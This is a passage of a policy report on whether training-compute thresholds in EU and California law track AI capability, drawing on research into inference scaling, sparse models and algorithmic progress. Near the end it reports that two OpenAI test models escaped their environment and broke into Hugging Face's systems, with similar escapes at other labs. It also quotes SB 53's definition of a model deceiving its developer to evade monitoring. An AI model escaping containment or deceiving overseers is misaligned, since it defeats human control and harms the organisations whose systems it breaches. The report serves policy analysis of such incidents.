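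The design could cause a training-compute threshold to cover too many models or too few. If a developer uses eight streams throughout training, a correct count is eight times as high as for an ordinary model of that size, which makes a false positive more likely. The European Commission's standard formula of six operations per parameter per token would miss seven-eighths of that work. But Chen and colleagues also showed that a developer can train an ordinary model first and add the streams near the end. If only the last 2% of the tokens went through eight streams, the total would rise by 14%. Most of the added computing would then happen when people use the model, and no training count would include it. Nobody has yet reported the method working near the size of a frontier model.

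### Teams of agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser and responding to the results. Several agents can divide a task among themselves, much as processors do, and they have similar problems when one part of the task depends on another.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when a team of agents does better than a single agent. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and gave single agents and teams the same total number of steps. In some teams, the agents worked without communicating and a program joined their results. Other teams used debate between agents, a coordinator that assigned and checked the work, or both. The table shows the change in success rate compared with a single agent.

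| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up steps that the team needed for the task.

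Compared with a single agent, the overhead was 58% for teams whose agents had no contact with each other, 263% for teams that debated, 285% for teams with a coordinator and 515% for teams with both debate and a coordinator. Using a team also tended to lower success rates on tasks that a single agent could already complete more than about 45% of the time, since there was less left to gain and the overhead was the same. Kim and colleagues built these patterns into a statistical model that picked the best structure in 87% of new cases. However, the model explained only 37% of the variation in success rates, and the software results are based on 20 problems for each combination tested.

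Because the budgets were equal, the losses show that dividing a fixed amount of computing can be wasteful, but not that a team with ten times the budget would do worse than one agent. The models also date from 2025, and later ones may coordinate better.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), published in November, studied larger teams of agents that build applications. As the team grew, the number of tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while total token use rose throughout. The team size with the fewest tokens per agent is not necessarily the one that produces the best software or the most work per token. The later rise in tokens per agent suggests that, beyond some size, agents devote a growing share of their effort to coordinating with each other.

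### How far a larger token budget takes an agent

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied how results change when an agent can use many more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) covers tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare. Most evaluations set one token limit and report one score, but AISI raised the limit step by step and recorded how many tasks the models completed at each limit.

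Scores continued to rise well beyond the usual token limits. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. In AISI's own set of short cybersecurity tasks, about 8% were solved only when agents used 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. No model completed a longer exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

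AISI also estimated time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On the cybersecurity tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so using twenty times as many tokens made the horizon seven times as long. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

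Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones. For models released over the previous year, AISI estimated that progress was about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. But on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within its normal budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

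The study measures the effect of total inference compute and does not isolate the effect of parallel computing. An agent can use 50 million tokens in one long attempt or spread them over many shorter ones, and the published results do not show how much each contributed. Serial computing is probably important on long tasks, since an agent has to see what went wrong before it can fix it.

Even the largest of these budgets requires few operations. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so 50 million tokens take about 10^19 operations, a millionth of the European threshold. At the prices Yang and colleagues list for Claude Opus 5.5, 50 million tokens cost between $200, if the model only reads them, and $1,000, if it writes them all.

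### Inference in the law

No enacted threshold counts the operations that a finished model performs for its users. The European count includes inference only when the output goes into training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European threshold, the revoked American order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them attaches a duty to inference. The laws of California, New York and Illinois have the same gap.

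In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Ord (2025) explains how this could produce false negatives. He cites an estimate that ten times as much inference can improve a model as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times the normal inference and performs like one trained with 10^27, or 1,000 times as much pretraining. This is within the estimated range, since four tenfold increases in inference would be worth between 81 and 10,000 times as much pretraining. A model far below the European threshold would then perform like one far above California's.

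The example assumes that the gains continue through all four steps. Ord notes that they often stop after a few orders of magnitude, and that getting past such a plateau takes substantial research and engineering. The results on voting suggest that the gains will last longest in work that a machine can check, such as finding software flaws, where an agent can try an attack and see whether it succeeds. Advice on making a biological weapon is much harder to check without a laboratory.

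Defenders of thresholds can correctly reply that heavy inference takes a lot of computing at scale. If a model needs 100 times as much computing for each task, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many tasks. Suppose a model with 50 billion active parameters uses 10,000 times the 1,000 tokens of a normal answer. Each answer then takes about 10^18 operations, so a million answers take about 10^24, as much as training the model in Ord's example.

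Cost does little to stop someone who needs only a few answers. Ten million tokens cost about $6 at the price that Yang and colleagues list for GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest model in their paper. Ord likewise argues that heavy inference makes a stolen or published model less useful to someone who wants to run a business on it, but that more models come within reach of someone who wants help with a single dangerous task.

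A better reply is that inference depends on the trained model. Sampling can't find what a model never produces, and large models also benefit from extra inference. If everyone uses ten times as much inference compute, the models with the most training compute will probably still be the most capable. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large inference budgets is consistent with this, although those models differ in more than their training compute. This supports using a threshold to pick out the leading models for examination, but not treating a fixed number of training operations as a fixed level of danger. As inference becomes cheaper, users can get more capability from a model just below the threshold.

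How regulators test the models that exceed a threshold also matters. An evaluator that had limited an agent to 2.5 million tokens would have reported a horizon of 2 hours for a system that can handle 14-hour tasks, and so would have wrongly cleared a model that the threshold had flagged. Europe's code of practice for the most advanced models partly addresses this problem. Ord points out that it requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess risk.

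Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 operations for models whose later training prepares them for heavy inference, and admits that this would make the rules more complicated. The lower threshold might also cover far more models than intended. Most leading developers now train their models to reason at length, so it could become the main threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10^24 operations costs only about $700,000.

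Rules could also apply to inference directly. Ansari lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and judges that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. For example, cloud companies could check who their customers are and keep records of heavy use, as some proposals ask them to do for training. These checks are harder for inference, because a training customer rents thousands of chips for months, while the users of a finished model send huge numbers of small requests. Monitoring those requests also intrudes much more on privacy than monitoring training does.

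A technical basis does not guarantee a working safeguard, and Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a company or agency that has a state's resources and runs the model itself. The ratings also assume that a large commercial provider serves the model. Parallel attempts do not need fast links between machines, so someone with a published model can run them on ordinary rented computers or at home, where no provider sees the requests.

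## Whether equal compute means equal capability across architectures and training methods

Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ in capability because some designs and training methods gain more from each training operation. The best-studied design change is the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, which began in 2017. Transformers used chips more fully and learned more from each operation. Using chips more fully doesn't change the operation count, but learning more from each operation allows models below any given threshold to be more capable.

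### Transformers and recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time, updating a running summary after each one. It can't process the thousandth token until it has finished the 999 before it, so its span grows with the length of the text.

At each position in a text, a transformer uses the earlier positions directly, through a calculation called attention, rather than relying on a running summary. During training the whole text is known in advance, so chips can work on every position at once. For a text of 4,096 tokens, a transformer with 24 layers runs 24 layers in sequence, while a recurrent network takes at least 4,096 sequential steps. This advantage disappears when generating new text, because both kinds of network must then produce each token before starting the next.

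Recurrent networks can use many chips by processing many texts in parallel, but the critical batch size limits the number of texts. A batch of 4 million tokens holds about 1,000 texts of 4,096 tokens each. A recurrent layer can process one token from each text at a time, or about 1,000 tokens, while a transformer layer can process all 4 million at once. Newer recurrent designs, such as Mamba (2023), simplify the recurrent update so that chips can compute it for all positions in parallel.

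The time chips sit idle while training a recurrent network doesn't count towards a compute threshold, but in practice developers decide which runs to attempt based on how long they would take. A run that takes three months at 40% utilisation would take two and a half years at 4%.

The gain per operation is harder to measure. Vaswani and colleagues at Google, who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), compared it with Google's earlier recurrent system on translation from English to German:

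| System | Training operations | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent system | 2.3 × 10^19 | 24.6 |
| Small transformer | 3.3 × 10^18 | 27.3 |
| Large transformer | 2.3 × 10^19 | 28.4 |

The small transformer did better than the recurrent system with an estimated one-seventh of the operations. "Attention Is All You Need" estimates operations by multiplying chip time by an assumed speed for each type of chip, which for the transformers' chips was close to the peak. This method counts idle time as work. If the recurrent system's chips were idle more often, part of the apparent saving in operations was a reduction in idle time.

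Gundlach and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. That is about 2.5-fold a year, consistent with the nine-month doubling time that defenders of thresholds cite. When they removed innovations from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations in the literature added a further factor of less than ten. Most of the rest came from replacing the standard recurrent network with the transformer, whose advantage grew with the size of the training run. They could explain a gain of about 6,930-fold by extrapolating that advantage to large runs.

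One design's compute advantage over another grows with scale when its loss falls faster with compute. Suppose, with invented figures, that a transformer and a recurrent network reach the same loss at 10^17 operations, and that beyond this point reducible loss scales as compute to the power of −0.05 for the transformer and −0.04 for the recurrent network. The recurrent network then needs 10^22 operations to match a transformer trained with 10^21, and 10^27 to match one trained with 10^25. Because the transformer's advantage grows from tenfold to a hundredfold between these runs, a regulator who wants to know how far an innovation has weakened a threshold needs measurements from runs near that threshold.

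### Sparse models

In an ordinary (dense) model, every token passes through every parameter. In a sparse model, such as a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router scores the experts in each layer and sends the token only to the few that score highest. The operation count depends on the number of active parameters, meaning the ones a given token uses.

Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. By the standard formula, training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the European threshold. A dense model with a trillion parameters would have needed 9.3 × 10^25 operations for the same text. A dense model with 32 billion parameters would have needed the same number of operations as Kimi K2 but would have had far less capacity to store what it learned.

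How much the extra parameters help depends on the model's design and the size of the training run. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) added experts without adding operations per token and reported pretraining up to seven times as fast on the same hardware. Developers have since made their models sparser. According to a comment on the forum essay *My picture of the present in AI*, GPT-4 uses roughly one in eight of its parameters for each token, and Kimi K2 uses roughly one in thirty.

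Two models from 2024 show how this can affect a threshold: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model released in July, and DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model released in December. The scores are from DeepSeek's technical report and are for both models before their later training stages.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training operations | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
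| General knowledge (MMLU) | 84.4% | 87.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 54.9% | 65.2% |

DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama on all three tests with less than a tenth of the operations, yet the European threshold covers Llama but not DeepSeek-V3. Sparsity may not explain the whole gap, because DeepSeek also used different training data and had five more months to improve its methods. The cause hardly matters to a regulator, because as a measure of capability, the operation count is wrong by the same factor either way.

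Sparse models save operations but not memory. All trillion parameters of a model like Kimi K2 have to sit in the chips' memory, and the chips have to send tokens to the right experts. A sparse model can therefore need a large, well-connected cluster even when its operation count is low.

### How fast algorithms improve

Progress is hard to measure over several years because benchmarks saturate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that two models never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through other models tested on both. The method makes no assumption about how capability grows with time or compute, so its results can be used to study how quickly the compute needed for a given score has fallen. The paper estimates a fall of about sixfold a year.

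At that rate, the time for a tenfold fall is log 10 / log 6, or 1.29 years. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months and 10^24 in about 31. Other estimates of the yearly gain lead to very different results:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a tenfold fall | Operations needed after three years for what first took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 3.6 years | 1.5 × 10^25 |
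| 2.5-fold (doubling every nine months) | 2.5 years | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| sixfold | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| tenfold | 12 months | 1.0 × 10^23 |

At the sixfold rate, a legislature that lowers its threshold tenfold makes up for only 15 months of progress.

The lowest rate in the table comes from an experiment in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on many combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

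This is much lower than sixfold because Patel and Han used only public methods and studied pretraining alone, while the benchmark scores of released models reflect every stage of training. Their models were also tiny, trained with a millionth of the compute set by the European threshold, and an innovation whose benefit grows with scale has little effect at that size.

They warn against concluding that work on model design achieved little. They think it mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing failures that appear as models and clusters grow. Such work lets more training runs cross a compute threshold, while better data lets a developer reach the same capability without crossing it. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering helps large models less than small ones, because large models have spare capacity for poor-quality text.

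Training compute can overstate a model's capability, depending on how the developer divides it between model size and training text. Developers now train leading models on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as would give the lowest loss for the compute. This produces a smaller model that costs less to run but is weaker than a larger one trained with the same number of operations. A developer that plans to serve many users can therefore cross a threshold with a less capable model than the same compute could have produced.

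Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses hypothetical numbers to explain how the estimated yearly gain from better algorithms depends on the comparison chosen. In his example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, using better algorithms. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, the gain looks like 3.3-fold. But if the company retrains the new design with only 10^25 operations, the old algorithms might match the retrained model with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies rest on the first kind of comparison. He prefers the second for predicting progress with a fixed supply of chips. The first is closer to what a regulator needs for a threshold set near the largest runs,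 because it measures the gain at that scale.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4o with o1 suggested that a little reinforcement learning can add far more than the same amount of extra pretraining. It did not show how long such returns last. Khatri and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, with experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours. They found that a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve as reinforcement learning continues:

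Gain = (ceiling − starting rate) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the amount at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts with a success rate of 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and has a B of 1:

| Reinforcement learning compute | Success rate |
|---|---|
| one-tenth of M | 24% |
| M | 40% |
| ten times M | 56% |
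| a hundred times M | 60% |

The tenfold increase from one-tenth of M to M adds 16 percentage points, and so does the next tenfold increase. The third adds only 3, although it uses ten times as many operations as the second. Any law that gave reinforcement learning operations a fixed extra weight would undercount the early operations or overcount the late ones.

Khatri and colleagues also found that some choices in the training recipe change the performance ceiling, so a developer with a poor recipe can't catch up by using more compute. Other choices, such as how the method averages its errors or orders its tasks, mostly change how quickly the model approaches the ceiling. With a stable recipe, short runs predicted the outcome of a run of 100,000 chip-hours. Compute therefore predicts results well once the recipe is fixed, but it is a poor guide for comparing recipes.

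Such a ceiling applies to one starting model and one set of tasks. Developers can raise it with a stronger pretrained model or with new tasks, which they increasingly use AI to produce. Epoch AI cites Kimi K2, for which Moonshot had models generate practice environments, including tools, problems and grading rules. Existing counting rules don't clearly cover the computing operations used to generate such material.

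Broader trends in AI capabilities fit the view that reinforcement learning raised the capability gained per operation. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years covered as in the previous two, with the change in April 2024. Growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes came at roughly the time developers turned to reasoning models. The timing alone doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was the cause, since companies were also buying more chips and improving their pretraining.

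Anthropic's figures separate the effects of pretraining and later training a little better. 机器之心 reports that Claude Fable 5 had a pretraining loss of 0.250 and Fable 5.1, two months later, had 0.248. The capability score rose from 169.9 to 174.6. Because pretraining loss barely changed, most of that rise probably came from later training.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic announced that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of them had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the first author of the 2018 paper on batch sizes, made the announcement, and Kaplan repeated it the same day in his essay on pretraining loss. Both added that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute used to train Claude.

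*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports McCandlish's view that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than people had expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He also concluded that as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, progress may speed up even if training runs grow little. He therefore wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI accelerates research, as well as the size of single runs. He also said reliance on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the scope of regulation.

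机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks total training compute reflects capability much less well than pretraining loss does. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that Kaplan regards even loss as only a lower bound on capability. Kaplan also thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. If he is right, a company could build the world's most capable model without ever training one that meets California's definition of a frontier model.

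Anthropic did not disclose totals for individual models, the exceptions to "most", or its counting method. backslashN (2026) reports, in the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether the figure also includes synthetic data, grading models or the training of any larger model that taught a smaller one. Including discarded synthetic data can more than quadruple a count, which would lift a total of 5 × 10^25 above California's threshold.

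The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) points out in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that Anthropic did not explain which new algorithms it had used or how much each had contributed. This makes the company's account of what caused Claude's progress hard to check, even though the company has the best evidence.

In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, a forum user who estimates the size of unpublished models, showed how uncertain such estimates had been. Nesov had inferred the size of the Claude Opus 4 models partly from their prices, and had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter. The standard formula then gives about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, Nesov guessed 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25. A careful outsider had found both guesses plausible, yet they fall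 on opposite sides of California's threshold.

Nesov also pointed to the word "most". The statement would still be true if the largest Claude models, in the Mythos and Fable lines, had taken more than 10^26 operations. In that case, the threshold would still cover Anthropic's strongest models and miss only the ones just behind them, which would be a much smaller failure than Kaplan's forecast implies.

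McCandlish had some reason to play down the role of compute, since a reputation for efficiency is good for business. But he also expects that a threshold ten times lower, which Anthropic supports, would cover more Claude models and affect Anthropic more than it would most competitors. He bases this on Anthropic's belief that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their compute totals.

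*My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. A rough calculation from outside estimates gives a similar answer. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and training compute grows fourfold, algorithms supply about 56% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. At the slower rate of one doubling every nine months, they supply about 40%.

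### Compute as a resource for research

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Developing the efficient methods that keep a final training run small takes many other runs, so a developer with few chips could copy a published method but would struggle to discover a new one.

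*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which progress on algorithms is proportional to research labour (including work by AI) to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, ten times as much labour and compute would make progress ten times as fast, but ten times as much labour with the same compute would make it only about 3.5 times as fast, because researchers would have more ideas than they could test.

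METR had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli sees this as an argument for regulations that restrict research compute.

The existing thresholds cover little research compute. The European Commission lets developers leave out failed experiments, and California's definition counts only the operations that went into the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. Such figures would show how much compute a company uses to find better methods, which a count for one finished model can't show.

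### What remains of the correlation

When a developer keeps the same training method, more compute still produces a more capable model. Scaling laws are based on such comparisons, and companies rely on these laws when they commit millions of dollars to a training run. Kaplan has doubts about limits, but he notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

The relationship between compute and capability weakens quickly once the method changes, even within one company. Claude Opus 5.5 was built on a smaller pretrained model than Fable 5.2, and the two went through later training at the same time. As expected, the larger model scored higher on Anthropic's capability index, but only by 179.4 to 177.4. Fable 5, released in June, had scored 169.9. Three months later, Opus 5.5, from a line of smaller models, scored 7.5 points higher. Anthropic has not published how many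 operations it used to train any of these models, so the comparison can't show exactly how much compute the newer methods replaced.

Operation counts are an even less reliable guide to capability when comparing models from different companies, as the comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with Llama showed. A regulator could correct for this if it knew how efficient each developer was. It would need the loss or benchmark scores of several models from the same developer, and the number of operations used to train each one. OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss or benchmark scores for many of their models, but not the operation counts. Even with both, the correction would go out of date whenever training methods changed, and reinforcement learning would need a separate correction.

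Epoch AI expected in 2025 that frontier capabilities would continue to come from those who spend the most on compute. Anthropic's disclosure is compatible with that expectation if it refers to a company's total spending, including experiments. The disclosure is much harder to reconcile with a threshold for single training runs, because a company with an enormous research budget can now produce a leading model in a run of fewer than 10^26 operations.

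## How the thresholds have worked in practice

The European threshold of 10^25 operations has carried legal duties since August 2025, and California's threshold of 10^26 since January 2026. Forecasts and counts of the models above each threshold give some evidence about false positives. The best-known possible false negative is a break-in by two OpenAI models in July 2026, which California's law did not require OpenAI to report.

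### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models developers will release above each threshold by the end of 2028. It first projects that the world's supply of computing for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. It assigns 40% of that supply to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It then divides that share among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest accounted for about 90% of training compute.

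The table gives their median forecasts of the total released by the end of each year, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within its ranges. But they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, so this check supports it less than a test on new data would. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a separate forecast with similar numbers. It projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (about 10 in a slow scenario and 80 in a fast one) and more than 200 by 2030.

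The forecasts are more useful for estimating regulators' workload than for predicting false positives, because neither estimates how many of these models would be harmless. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, a model trained with 10^25 operations at the end of 2028 will be about as capable as one trained with 1.6 × 10^26 at the end of 2025. Many of the later models above the threshold will therefore be more capable than the first ones it covered. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the 10^25 threshold rises by 48 models between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, and they warn that such growth could strain regulators.

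### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold. Every three months, for example, a regulator could identify the largest training run so far and cover any new model within a factor of ten of it. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, about a third of the number they expect above a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2028.

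That stability comes largely from their assumptions that the share of compute going to models near the top stays roughly constant and that the largest run's share of the total is drawn from the same range every year. Under these assumptions, the number of models near the top is unlikely to grow much. The actual numbers from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, also with no clear trend. Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 such models in 2030, but its slow and fast scenarios have 3 and 56.

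A relative threshold would keep the workload manageable, but it could release a model from oversight just because other models had grown. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, three models exceed 10^28 operations by the end of 2028, which would put the relative threshold above 10^27. A new model trained with 9 × 10^26 operations would fall below that threshold, despite using about twice as many operations as xAI's Grok-3, the largest model of early 2025. Kumar and Manning think the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

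Under a relative threshold, the regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run. IT之家 notes that big AI companies generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. A developer therefore could not be sure whether the threshold covered it without a figure that only a competitor has.

### The count so far

Epoch AI publicly lists 33 models that it estimates at 10^25 operations or more, the newest from mid-2025. It also names 22 others that it thinks are below the threshold but cannot rule out. The 33 already fell within Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025, with half the year left. Only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, while the forecast for the end of the year was 3 to 11. The list stops too early to test the forecasts for 2026, but Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations suggests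 that the median forecast of 24 models above 10^26 may be too high.

Both the list and the forecasts rest mostly on outside estimates. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision and ten as speculative. Where developers had published too little, it often estimated compute from benchmark scores. On models whose compute it knew, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24, below the European threshold of 10^25.

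Inferring compute from capability also assumes the disputed relationship between the two. The start-up Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10^24 operations by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI listed the model at 10^25 anyway, because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model trained with that amount. A better training method would have produced the same scores from fewer operations.

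GPT-4, a model from 2023, shows how a compute threshold can produce a false positive. Epoch AI estimates that it took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. It is weak by the standards of late 2026, but a company that used as many operations today to train an equally weak model would have to meet the European duties unless it rebutted the presumption.

The number of models that European law covers could be lower or higher than the 33 on Epoch AI's list. Kumar and Manning point out that the law does not apply to models offered only outside the EU, such as some Chinese ones, and may not apply to those on the market before August 2025. Three of the 33 are video generators, and it is unclear whether these count as general-purpose models. But companies that modify a model may take on duties of their own, which would raise the number.

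California's higher threshold has probably produced few false positives because it has covered so few models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 when SB 53 was new, and that most of the law's requirements also depend on the developer's revenue. Brookings likewise says the law affects only a handful of companies. It mentions critics who fear a "regulatory cliff", where duties begin all at once at the threshold and companies have a reason to stay just below it.

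### The Hugging Face break-in

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered the disclosure rules in California's SB 53, and that OpenAI disclosed its incident voluntarily. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the Hugging Face incident did not meet the law's "reporting threshold".

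That phrase could refer to the amount of compute or to the amount of harm. The text of SB 53 contains both limits. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which the act defines as one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The act reserves "catastrophic risk" for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
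- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A break-in that exposes data and injures nobody does not fit the first or third definition, and would fit the second only if the damage were enormous. Only the fourth plausibly applies, since an escape from a test environment might involve deceiving the developer, but it also requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition of harm therefore probably excluded the incident on its own, regardless of the models' training compute.

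It has not been established whether the compute threshold also excluded the incident, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of the two models. All four definitions refer to a frontier model, so an incident involving a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is never reportable. IT之家 reported that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said reliance on 10^26 left the incident out of scope. His statement is not conclusive, since Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data and is campaigning for a lower threshold.

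Constantin reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would change the definition of a reportable incident and when in development the duty begins, but not the compute threshold.

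Even a reportable incident might not have become public, because the California Legislature exempted critical safety incident reports from the state's public records law. It also exempted companies' assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The state's emergency services office would have received a report, but Hugging Face's users might not have learned of the incident.

### Why California cannot quickly correct its threshold

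Earlier drafts of SB 53 were broader and easier to update. One version let the attorney general revise the definition of a "large developer" by regulation to keep up with technology, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators responded to opposition by removing that power, excluding models below the compute threshold, raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and dropping independent audits planned for 2030.

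These changes reduced the number of companies with duties, which lowered the risk of false positives. They also left the state unable to cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations without passing a new law. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written the stricter SB 1047. Pho reports that Wiener now considers Governor Gavin Newsom's choice of the narrower law a mistake.

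The California Department of Technology still reviews SB 53's definition of "frontier model" each year, but it can only recommend changes. The review is meant to ensure that the term applies to models at the frontier of AI development. If some of the most capable models take fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the present definition no longer meets that aim. The department must also follow any definition adopted in federal law, to the extent that it is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

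### The November 2026 recommendations

A second review began in September, when Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. The order came two years after he vetoed SB 1047 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He asked for recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors placed inside companies, ways to shut models down, and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

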